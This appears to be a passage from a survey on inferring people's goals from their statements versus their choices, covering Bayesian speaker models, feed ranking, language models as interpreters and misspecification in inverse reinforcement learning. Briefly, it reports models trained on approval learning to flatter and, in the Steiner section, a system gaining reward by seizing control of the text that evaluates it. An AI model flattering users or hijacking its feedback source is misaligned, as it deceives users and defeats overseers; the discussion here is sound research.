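The evidence cancels out and leaves him at 50/50. But if he thinks cautious clients are only 1.5 times as likely to make the statement, the odds fall to 0.375 and the probability that she is cautious is 27%. If he thinks they are eight times as likely, the probability is 67%. She has said and done the same things in all three cases, so the probabilities differ only because of how much he trusts her words relative to her choices.

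His answer also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If she took both risky funds because of the same tip from her brother, the second choice adds no new evidence. The odds that she is cautious are then 4 × 1/2 = 2, a probability of 67%. The prompts in Ellis and Huang's experiment were probably not independent of the choices either, since subjects could look at their choices while writing. Multiplying the two likelihoods would count some of the evidence twice.

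Independence can also fail because people choose which kind of signal to give, which Jeon and colleagues call "meta-choice". If someone switches a robot off when she could easily have nudged it onto another route, she probably thought no nudge would fix the problem. In their simulations, a robot that took this into account learned more from the same feedback, but it did worse when the simulated person had picked the kind of feedback without thinking. Similarly, a client who walks out of a viewing instead of complaining about the noise may have decided the flat was hopeless, or she may have left for an unrelated reason, such as needing to catch a bus.

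Builders who let a language model weigh a person's statements against her choices are still assuming how much to trust each, but they may not know what that assumption is. Ellis and Huang gave AI models both a subject's prompt and her choices, and looked at the questions where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang connect this gap with how the two companies train their models, though they didn't test that explanation. A user who switched assistants could be treated differently even if she said and did the same things.

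A more careful way to set relative trust is to measure it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) assigned people goals to pursue, then found the β that best explained each kind of feedback. They studied demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, not speech. Much earlier work set β to 1 or used one value for everything.

In simulations, measuring β improved what the robot learned when the feedback was noisy, and often when the simulated person had a consistent bias such as short-sightedness. It didn't help when the simulated person was too optimistic about what would happen. Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method with seven people, who found comparisons easy but demonstrations hard because the controls were slippery. Measuring β improved learning from demonstrations and made no difference to learning from comparisons.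 Measuring β helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

They found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, her feedback fits her true goal best at any value of β. But if someone does make a mistake, the probability of that mistake under her true goal shrinks exponentially as β rises. Suppose an adviser thinks a client is as likely to be cautious as not, and the client, who is cautious, clicks on the wrong fund. If he treats the click as 2 to 1 evidence that she isn't cautious, he still thinks there is a 33% chance that she is. If he treats it as 20 to 1 evidence, that chance falls to 5%.

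Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. This is sensible for a single kind of feedback, but it can mislead when words and choices conflict. If the adviser trusts all the evidence less and replaces every ratio with its square root, the statement counts 2 to 1 and each choice about 1.4 to 1, so the result is still 50/50. If he trusts only the statement less, the result favors the choices.

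Measuring β for statements would again mean assuming that people talk about assigned goals as they do about their own. Ghosal and colleagues say their own method requires them to "incept" a goal into someone's head. It is hard to imagine doing this for the values people care about most. How much we trust words relative to choices will then depend on a normative assumption, and people disagree about what it should be.

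### Feeds that follow clicks

Social media companies mostly use behaviour to decide what to show people. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts a user will reply to, share or linger on, and show her more of those. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed that Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all of the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see more like it.

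The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary:

| What users reported | Difference for the algorithm's tweets |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| The author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| The author was hostile to the user's political opponents or allies, as an out-group | +0.24 |

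The algorithm's tweets also left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed than with the most recent tweets. Users' behaviour suggests that they prefer the algorithm, but they say they prefer it only slightly overall and like its political tweets less. In this study, their words and behaviour conflicted mostly over politics.

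The observation model behind such a feed is part of the problem. Suppose a user replies to half of the tweets that infuriate her, whether or not she wants to see more of them. Her reply is then no evidence about what she wants. An algorithm that treats each reply as a sign of interest will fill her feed with things that infuriate her. A better model of why people reply would fix this, and it may need only a few statements to calibrate. An earlier method that Milli and colleagues describe takes roughly this approach, using engagement only as far as it predicts what users say they value. This suits platforms that have millions of clicks but very few survey answers.

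Following stated wishes has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user by whether the user had asked for more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may sincerely want to hear mostly from those who agree with them, and a system that follows their stated wishes would then show them mostly those views.

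This part of the study was exploratory, and 20 tweets is a small selection, especially since the algorithm chose half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also covered only a single moment, so it can't show how either kind of feed affects people over months.

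### Aspirations or behaviour

The argument for trusting behaviour is that choices have more consequences than statements for the person who makes them. People describe themselves as they would like to be, and they overstate what they would pay. Lai and colleagues argue from their email study that designers should learn from behaviour rather than surveys. A system that acted on every stated intention to read more serious books would give people books they never open.

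Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, take the opposite view and argue for aligning AI with what people aspire to instead of what their behaviour reveals. People say they want an accurate and honest AI, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with or flatter them, and models trained on those ratings learn to flatter. Similarly, someone who scrolls through videos until two in the morning has not shown that she prefers videos to sleep, because present bias and a product designed to hold her attention explain her scrolling just as well.

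Kazeev and Phan also want all AI systems to meet a fixed minimum standard, which would override people's stated views as well as their behaviour. A system should aim to be competent, meaning that its advice works, and should stay within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would measure these against outside evidence, such as the results of forecasts, rather than users' approval. For example, they cite surveys in Iraq and Lebanon in which fewer than half of respondents said that taking a bribe on the job is never justifiable, but they would not have an AI help with bribery in either country. Beyond this minimum, they would let systems adapt to people's differing values.

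One difficulty is who decides which aspirations count. Kazeev and Phan choose ones they regard as nearly universal, and they address the objection that this choice reflects their own values. They also see a danger in judging a system only by results. An AI trying to get a patient to finish her treatment might exaggerate how well the treatment works, so they require honesty even when dishonesty would lead to a good result.

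A larger difficulty is that the standard doesn't settle most conflicts between words and choices. A letting agent can be accurate, honest and lawful whether he shows the client quiet flats or cheap ones. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good result, so the system still has to find out that goal. There are good reasons in their argument not to treat approval or clicks as the truth, but the agent can't use it to calculate how far to trust the client's words.

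Kanwal and Tran doubt that there is a general answer. If preferences range from momentary wants to lasting values, it is unclear which kind a system should follow. The late-night viewer may want both the next video and a good night's sleep, and a rule that always favours one kind of preference would be wrong for some people. For example, someone who usually works all evening and says she has no time for films may be better off if a system gives weight to the one evening she spent watching one.

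### Why did she choose the main road?

Sometimes a builder can avoid a general rule by finding out why words and choices conflict in a particular case. Take the client who asked for quiet and then rented a flat on a main road:

| Why she rented it | Better evidence of what she wants |
|---|---|
| She couldn't afford a quiet one | Her statement |
| She viewed it on a Sunday and thought it was quiet | Her statement |
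| She had asked for quiet because she was shy about money | Her choice |
| She discovered that she liked living near the shops | Her choice |
| She was tired of looking and took the first flat on offer | Depends on the normative assumption |

If the agent has a quiet flat at the same rent, he can distinguish between some of these explanations by offering it to her. If she takes it, she probably wasn't drawn by the shops. If he has told her about the traffic and she still turns it down, he can set aside both the rent and the Sunday viewing as explanations.

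The conflict between the client's words and her choices can also be informative. If her goal is the same when she speaks as when she chooses, the difference must come from something else, such as embarrassment when she speaks or haste when she chooses. A system that compared many such differences might learn which biases affect speech and which affect action, with fewer assumptions than it would need to study either alone. But it would miss any bias that affects both. If the client wrongly believes that ground-floor flats are always damp, she will say she wants to live higher up and will rent a flat higher up, so her words and choices will agree despite her mistake.

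## Using a language model to interpret statements

A language model may already contain the speaker model that researchers have been trying to write down, because its training text includes many explanations of what people meant or really wanted. Novels, letters and advice columns are full of them. An experienced letting agent can often guess why a client who asked for quiet rents a flat on a main road, because he has heard people explain one another all his life. A language model is trained on far more of these explanations than he will ever hear.

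Armstrong, who had helped to prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals, made this proposal himself. He thought that the theorem still held, but that builders might no longer have to write out normative assumptions by hand. Text describes what people do and what they want, and it contains people's judgements about which actions go with which wants. A model that learns to predict the text also learns those judgements, and a builder can elicit them by asking it questions. The builder is still making the normative assumption that people's usual judgements about each other's goals are right.

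Armstrong tried the idea informally on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He described Kasparov making a slightly inferior move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did. Armstrong then changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, whom Kasparov was trying to encourage to play. The answer was now that it was hard to be sure, but that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

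The second prompt revealed much of the answer by mentioning the encouragement, and a few prompts don't amount to an experiment. Armstrong claimed only that GPT-3 had some judgement and that later models would have more. He also warned that a model's fluent writing about "human flourishing" may not match what people mean by the term, especially in situations nobody has described yet.

One reader raised a different problem. OpenAI had further trained some versions of GPT-3 on human feedback without publishing the details, and it could have chosen different raters or instructions. Anyone who builds on such a model gets assumptions from both the training text and the raters, and can't easily tell them apart.

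### Asking for the goal or scoring the statement

A builder can use a language model to interpret a client's words in two ways. The simpler way is to give the model the words and ask what she wants. The other is to have the model estimate, for each goal on a list, how likely a client with that goal would be to say those words, and then apply Bayes' rule. In a reply to Armstrong, another researcher suggested something close to the second method, using the model to predict behaviour from goals and then inverting it to infer goals from behaviour.

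He reasoned that text rarely describes what somebody did and then correctly names the goal behind it. When writers do name a goal, they are often wrong or leave most of it out. Descriptions of what people say and do are much more common, so a model should be better at predicting a statement from a goal than a goal from a statement.

Scoring also lets the builder see where an answer comes from. Suppose a model, asked directly, gives a probability of 0.90 that the client wants quiet. When asked for separate estimates, it gives an 80% chance that a client who wants quiet would say "I want somewhere quiet", and a 50% chance that a client who wants low rent would say the same. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, those estimates imply a probability of 0.62 that the client wants quiet. The two answers conflict, so at least one of them is wrong. The builder can check the 50% by assigning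 goals to volunteers and recording what they say, but can't check the 0.90 in the same way because it combines the prior and the speaker model in one number.

In Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment on exaggerated prices, doing the calculation outside the model worked much better than asking the model directly, at least for models from 2024. But scoring may be sensitive to how the goals are worded. If the builder describes one goal as "wants a quiet flat", the client's sentence repeats a word from the description, and that repetition alone may raise the model's estimate. Describing each goal in several ways would help show how much this matters.

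The same reply to Armstrong listed other difficulties. A person's real goal may be hard to put into words. The description "wants a quiet flat" leaves out how much extra rent, lost daylight or extra walking the person would accept in exchange for quiet. A description that included all this might be so unlike ordinary text that the model's predictions from it would be unreliable. The system that finally acts also needs numbers, rather than a paragraph, to compare flats.

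Several goals may also fit the same statement. Someone who wants to get fit and someone who wants approval may both say "I want to exercise more". If a model names only the most likely goal, the reader can't see this ambiguity. Scoring how likely the statement is under each goal on a list would show that it is about equally likely under these two, but only if the builder had included the desire for approval on the list.

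Armstrong imagined a looser procedure, in which he would repeatedly ask the model what it predicts a person prefers, how to check that prediction and what further information would help. This might reveal goals the builder had missed, but the answers would still depend on the model's unstated assumptions.

### Predicting the words and missing the meaning

An older worry is that a system can become very good at predicting what people say without learning what they mean. *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) considers a system that learns a concept from examples people give it. The rule that fits the examples best is "the things the humans would give as examples", which includes their mistakes. If a realistic plastic strawberry would fool the people choosing the examples, the best-fitting rule counts it as a strawberry. Similarly, the best rule for predicting which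 flats a client will call quiet includes the one that seemed quiet because she viewed it on a Sunday.

Steiner hoped to fix this by treating each example as someone's attempt to point at something, so that the system looks for what that person is pointing at. But the system must first be told who is doing the pointing, and it has to pick out that person rather than the whole process that produces the examples, including the errors. Specifying the person also means pointing at something and hoping the system interprets it correctly, so Steiner faced the same problem again.

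Steiner later sketched a system that would learn how people think about each other from the way they use language. According to *The Artificial Intentional Stance*, people predict each other by reasoning about desires and abilities, even if they would admit that everyone is made of particles. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. The system would use one internal representation for both sentences and states of the world, so its designers could enter a phrase such as "human values satisfied" and it would choose actions that led to a matching state.

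A critic replied that a system rewarded for making "you did what we wanted" appear could do best by taking control of whatever supplies the text. Steiner agreed that this was a serious problem, because the most accurate way to predict the text is to treat it as the physical output of a keyboard. He thought that learning the patterns shared by language and the world would reduce this risk, because a hijacked keyboard doesn't look much like what the sentence describes, but he had no proof that this would be enough.

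A language model that only interprets a client's request takes no actions itself, but its errors can cause harm when another program searches for whatever scores best on its interpretation. Suppose the model's interpretation of "a quiet flat" matches the client's except for one listing in a thousand, a windowless storeroom that gets a perfect score for quiet. A human agent who looks through 10 listings has about a 1% chance of coming across a storeroom. A program that searches 5,000 listings for the highest score has about a 99% chance of finding one, and it will recommend it. An interpretation that is accurate enough for a small search can therefore fail in a much larger one.

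Steiner also worried that a machine might classify the examples correctly using concepts no person would recognise. An image classifier might identify dogs by the texture of their fur, for instance, and then misclassify a hairless dog. He compared teaching a machine to teaching an ancient Roman. The Roman could learn to pick out horses from a few gestures, because he already has the concept, but he would need many lessons to recognise potassium-40.

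Language models have made this worry less pressing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that initial training on vast amounts of human text plausibly gives AI systems many human-like concepts, including helpfulness and honesty. *Natural language alignment* uses the same point to answer the objection that a short command contains too little information to direct a powerful system, since the system's understanding of language would supply the rest. This is a good reason to expect sensible readings of ordinary requests, but a weaker reason to trust the system's readings in the unusual cases that a powerful search turns up, because people have written much less about them.

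### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Experiments can partly answer whether a language model has a good model of people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five language models from 2024 on predicting people's choices from their goals and inferring their goals from their choices.

In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, in 9,831 problems that people had already answered. The rational choice here is the gamble with the higher expected value, which is each prize multiplied by its probability and added up. In the second task, the models saw choices between groups of sweets and judged which choices showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. Somebody who takes one sweet instead of two others, for example, probably likes it a lot. A harder version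 replaced the sweets with electric shocks. The table shows the correlations for GPT-4o when it reasoned before answering:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People's choices of gamble and the rational choice | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and the rational choice | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o's inferences about sweets and people's inferences | 0.97 |
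| GPT-4o's inferences about shocks and people's inferences | 0.87 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the better bet, which they don't. Without the reasoning step, its predictions were less rational but even further from what people chose. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people chose.

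Yet GPT-4o's inferences about what somebody likes were almost the same as people's. Liu and colleagues explain this with an older finding that people also overestimate how rational others are when interpreting their choices. The result fits Armstrong's proposal well, because it suggests that models learn people's habits of interpretation. But it also shows the proposal's limit, since agreement with human judges can't reveal an error that the judges share. If the agent and the model both treat renters' choices as sensible, both will infer from the flat on the main road that the client didn't care much about quiet, when she may just have been tired of looking.

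Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same gambles, so it is unclear whether the models were worse at this than people are. Both tasks also used choices rather than statements. A model that overestimates how sensibly people bet might still account for their shyness about money when interpreting what they say.

Later studies of newer models have mostly tested how the models themselves choose, which is only indirect evidence of how they expect people to choose. The results are mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that simulated participants in business experiments were on average more rational than real ones. But in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), models playing simple games exaggerated the ways people depart from rational play. Bini,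 Cong and colleagues (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. They found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. A builder therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that every model errs towards rationality.

Models can also make human-like choices for reasons that differ from people's. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that, in tasks where the player learns from experience, the models' overall choices resembled people's but came from a strong tendency to follow the most recent results.

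Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found something similar in shopping. They had 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Psychological theory holds that people who think of a purchase as a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price, and so buy the premium version more often. All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested a treat. Sun and colleagues could measure how much weight ten of the models gave to price and quality. But both weights shifted as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. Neither larger models nor reasoning reliably fixed this.

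For inferring goals, the weights a person gives to different features matter more than the choices they make. An estate agent may correctly predict that a client will take the more expensive flat, but if he is wrong about whether she chose it because it was quiet or because she liked the kitchen, he will show her the wrong flats next time.

### What most people want and what this client wants

The strongest recent evidence that language models can predict what people value comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 28 short biographies of fictional people, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. They also put the same questions to GPT-5.4, instructing it to respond as an American adult. They did this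 before publishing the human data, so the model couldn't have learned the answers from the survey's results.

GPT-5.4's answers predicted a person's choice better than another person's answers did. Abdel Haq and colleagues report this as correlations of 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, against 0.22 between two people. Converted into how often the predictor names the life that the person chose, the figures are:

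| Predictor | Right |
|---|---|
| Another person | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| Somebody who always knew which life most people prefer | 71% |
| Somebody who always knew which life this person prefers | 85% |

The last two rows follow from Abdel Haq and colleagues' model of how people answer. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time. The researchers estimate from this that people answer at random about 30% of the time, so even somebody who knew their preferences perfectly would often predict their answers wrongly. The researchers also estimate that, for a typical pair, 80% of people truly prefer one option and 20% prefer the other.

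GPT-5.4 therefore did nearly as well as any predictor could using only what most people prefer. It beat individual people partly because their answers are noisier and partly because some of them hold the minority preference. To get from 71% to 85%, a predictor needs information about the particular person.

Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to supply that knowledge. They gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added her ratings of eight statements about herself, such as "Living a long life is very important to me." With all this information, the correlation between the model's choices and hers rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly, and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The information changed the model's choices a good deal, but didn't reliably bring them closer to hers.

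This part of the study bears most directly on interpreting statements. Its result is discouraging but not conclusive, because eight ratings, however well a listener understands them, may reveal little about whether somebody would prefer a touring musician's life to a pastor's. An interview would provide more information. The researchers say they can't establish the preferences of specific individuals.

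The prior should represent what most people want, and the speaker model should represent what one person means by their words. The study is good evidence that a language model can supply the prior. Suppose that 80% of clients want quiet more than low rent, and a client says, "I'd rather save the money." If clients who want low rent are ten times as likely to say this, the probability that she wants low rent rises from 0.20 to 0.71. A system that assumes they are only twice as likely to say it raises the probability to 0.33 and keeps showing her quiet flats. Although its prior is right about most clients, the system would still be wrong about this one after she had told it what she wanted.

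### Working out one value from another

A client will leave most of what she cares about unsaid, however well a system interprets what she does say. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, and argues that it is easier to solve than it looks because people value many things as means to other things. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy.

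He describes the value of an outcome o, such as having a flu vaccination, as:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The term r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake. The sum runs over the other outcomes x that she thinks it affects, such as catching flu, and Impact measures how much better she expects things to go because of o. In the simplest case it is:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

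Suppose a client tells the agent that she wants to sleep well, and that a good night is worth 10 to her and a bad one 0. She believes she would sleep well with probability 0.9 in a flat with double glazing and 0.5 in one without. Double glazing is then worth 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4 to her, even if she has never mentioned windows. A reward function that recorded only that double glazing is worth 4 would omit the reason she values it, so it would still favour double glazing in a silent village, where it would not affect her sleep.

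De Font-Reaulx proposes to represent these connections as a network of causes. A language model seems well suited to filling in this network, since most of the links are common knowledge, though he doesn't discuss using one. He also objects that purely statistical methods need precedents, which many situations lack. A language model can help here because it can connect traffic noise to sleep without records of earlier clients in the same position.

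Inferring ends from means is harder. De Font-Reaulx suggests that if we see Miriam getting a flu vaccination, we can infer that she wants to avoid flu. She probably does, but she might also be getting it because her employer insists or because she visits an elderly relative. The inference also assumes that people's values fit together. If a client makes up her mind about balconies only when somebody asks, her answer may not follow from anything else she wants.

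The formula uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. If the client thinks double glazing only keeps out the cold, the formula leaves out its effect on her sleep, even though that effect would be worth 4 to her. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI system should do for somebody who values smoking only because he wrongly believes it is harmless, but leaves the question open. The letting agent's case is easier because he can tell his client what double glazing does and see whether she changes her mind.

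## Testing the inferred goals and acting while in doubt

An inferred goal is hard to check because no one can directly observe what the client wants. A builder has to test something else and use the result to judge whether the inferred goal is right. The main options are to try the system on simulated people whose goals are known, see whether it predicts new choices, compare different ways of asking, and find out whether people later endorse what it did for them.

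### Known goals and new choices

In a simulation, the tester gives each client a goal, generates her statements from a speaker model and counts how often the system recovers the goal. This reveals mistakes in the calculations and shows how many statements the system needs. But if the system interprets the statements with the same speaker model that generated them, the test can't reveal mistakes about how people talk. Suppose the system assumes that clients are open about money. If they are, it gives each client who asks for quiet a 0.89 probability of wanting it, and 89% of them do. If half of the clients who want low rent ask for quiet instead, the system still gives a probability of 0.89, but only 62% of those who ask for quiet want it. A tester learns more from simulated speakers who break the system's assumptions, though only about the faults that the tester thought to include.

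Real people have faults nobody anticipated, but their goals are unknown, so builders usually test whether a system predicts choices that weren't in its training data. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, describe how a system with the wrong goal can pass this test. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system with the right goal would do better if it also had an exact model of how the work leads to that goal, but small errors in that model could bring its score below 99%. In that case, a builder who kept the better predictor would keep the system with the wrong goal. The mistake would become obvious only if a short cut appeared, because she would take it and the system would predict that she'd carry on with the boring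 task.

People who work towards a goal behave differently in detail from people who enjoy the work, so one might expect the right goal to fit their behaviour best in the end. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring. They point out that language models built around the grammatical structure of sentences had predicted the next word less well than models that ignored it, although linguistic theory gave reasons to include it. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the goal, which in this example would mean testing what she does when there is a short cut.

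A wrong model can also lead to very confident conclusions. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a probability close to 1 to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began. A learner that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

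More varied tests don't always help. Bob, a long-term smoker in the same essay, would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but most people would not want an AI assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They would be relying on what they know about addiction, a normative assumption that his behaviour doesn't reveal.

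Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting people's actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning their values. It isn't necessary because someone might know that Alice wants to finish her task and still guess wrongly every morning about whether she will start.

### Agreement and endorsement

A builder can also ask about the same goal in different ways, for instance by having a client rate flats one day and choose between pairs of flats the next. If the results differ, at least one is misleading or the client hasn't made up her mind. If they agree, the strength of that evidence depends on whether both could be wrong for the same reason.

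Suppose there are two possible goals and each method identifies the right one 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the methods agree for 68% of clients, and 94% of the goals they agree on are correct. If both methods make exactly the same errors, they agree for every client but are still right only 80% of the time. Perfect agreement can therefore be weaker evidence than partial agreement, especially when the two methods share a cause of error, such as the client's embarrassment about money.

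Checking whether people later endorse an inferred goal comes closer to what most people mean by getting the goal right. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that people's decisions reflect their values better when they have spent longer thinking, consulted experts or tried the options. On that view, a system needs to predict only the choices people would make after enough reflection. Steinhardt and Evans regard turning this into a safe and practical method as an unsolved problem.

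The letting agent could ask the client after a month whether she is glad she took the flat. By then she knows about the traffic and the neighbours, so her answer is better informed than anything she said before. But she can't compare the flat with ones he never showed her, and his own questions may have shaped what she wants. She has also already signed the lease, so the test comes too late to prevent an expensive mistake.

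Some errors go undetected in every test that uses real people. The client who wrongly believes that ground-floor flats are damp will still be glad a month later that she avoided one. The agent would discover the mistake only by checking whether the building's ground-floor flats are damp.

### How much does a wrong model matter?

No test can show that a speaker model is exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong goal or a completely wrong one. Research on this question covers behaviour in general, and its experiments used movement and control tasks, not speech. The mathematics can apply to statements too, since speaking is a kind of action, but the experiments can't be used to estimate how large the errors would be in goals inferred from speech.

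Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. In both, a learner picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely under an assumed model of the person. The pessimistic theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any such task, assumed model and set of observed actions, the person's real behavior could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its largest possible value.

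In a simplified version of their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to know whether she likes high or low numbers. She picks 1, so the learner concludes that she likes high ones. But suppose that people who like low numbers are also drawn to a tiny interval at the top. They are more likely to pick any given number in it than any given number outside it, but the interval is so narrow that they rarely land in it. The learner's model, which leaves out this attraction, is almost exactly right about how people behave overall but completely wrong about what picking 1 means. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the attraction would have to fall on exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe.

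Their optimistic theorem limits the damage:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations she encounters. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so improving the model is worthwhile.

The theorem requires the data to determine a single true reward. It also requires both the person's behaviour and the model to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, where c measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her prefer vanilla.

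The size of c matters a great deal. If D is 0.05 and c is 2, the average squared error is at most 0.05, so a weight on a scale from 0 to 1 would typically be off by no more than about 0.22. If c is 0.2, the limit on the typical error rises to about 0.71, which is too loose to tell us much about the weight.

Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that violates the log-concavity condition, and speech can easily violate it too. A traveller who doesn't mind stops won't mention them. One with a moderate preference for direct flights may ask for one. One with a strong preference, who has flown direct on every trip her agent booked, may also say nothing because she thinks he knows. Silence is then most likely at both ends of the scale, so the theorem doesn't apply.

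The first experiments simulated people moving around three small grids towards a goal of unknown value. Some of these people underestimated how often they would slip off course, and others were short-sighted. Later experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the steering. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push, while others were still learning to play. In all these tests, when the errors in the model were small, the errors in the inferred reward were small too.

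They also recorded ten real people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players' combined behaviour, then moved the learner's assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the learner was estimating a single number, and every step moved the model directly towards the correct one. Builders who don't know the correct model may fix one error and leave another that it used to cancel. Milli and Dragan showed that this can make the inferences worse.

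### Which mistakes are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions still leave the inferred reward good enough to use. They studied three standard models of behaviour and two criteria for "good enough". The looser criterion requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

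| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| People choose better actions more often (Boltzmann rationality) | Any, provided the best actions are still the likeliest and every action has some chance | Only a wrong value for how reliably people choose (β) |
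| People act as randomly as they can while still collecting reward (maximal causal entropy) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

A learner should allow for people's mistakes, because one that assumes perfect choices has no protection when that assumption is wrong. The Boltzmann model can handle haste and carelessness as long as people still choose the best action more often than any other. It doesn't protect against a bias that makes a worse action the most common one. For example, if most clients who want low rent ask for quiet, a learner that assumes clients usually say what they want will get their goals wrong.

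Skalse and Abate find a wrong β harmless when there is unlimited data of one kind, because the error only scales all the rewards by the same factor. This doesn't contradict the warning from Ghosal and colleagues against setting β too high, which concerns limited feedback, where a single mistake can count for too much. An agent that combines words with choices still needs the right β for each.

None of the three models can guarantee that the learner will identify the best policies if it is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, or about the discount factor, which measures how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A small change in the discount factor can have a large effect over long delays. If rewards lose 1% of their value each day, a reward 100 days away counts for 37% of its value. If they lose 5% a day, it counts for only 0.6%. To explain why someone does boring work for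 99 days, a learner using the 5% figure would have to infer a final reward about 60 times as large as a learner using the 1% figure would.

These results treated a nearly right reward as wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later measured how wrong it is. The paper uses a distance between two reward functions that runs from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Even the smallest error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed outcomes of actions, can produce a distance of 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. No model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward when the observed behaviour is slightly off.

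An example makes the last of these findings easier to accept. Suppose one client barely prefers quiet flats and picks one 50.5% of the time, while another barely prefers lively flats and picks a quiet one 49.5% of the time. An observer whose count is off by one percentage point could mistake one client for the other and infer the opposite preference. By the measure that Skalse and Abate use, this is the worst possible mistake. But these clients hardly care which kind of flat they get, so either would lose little by getting the wrong one.

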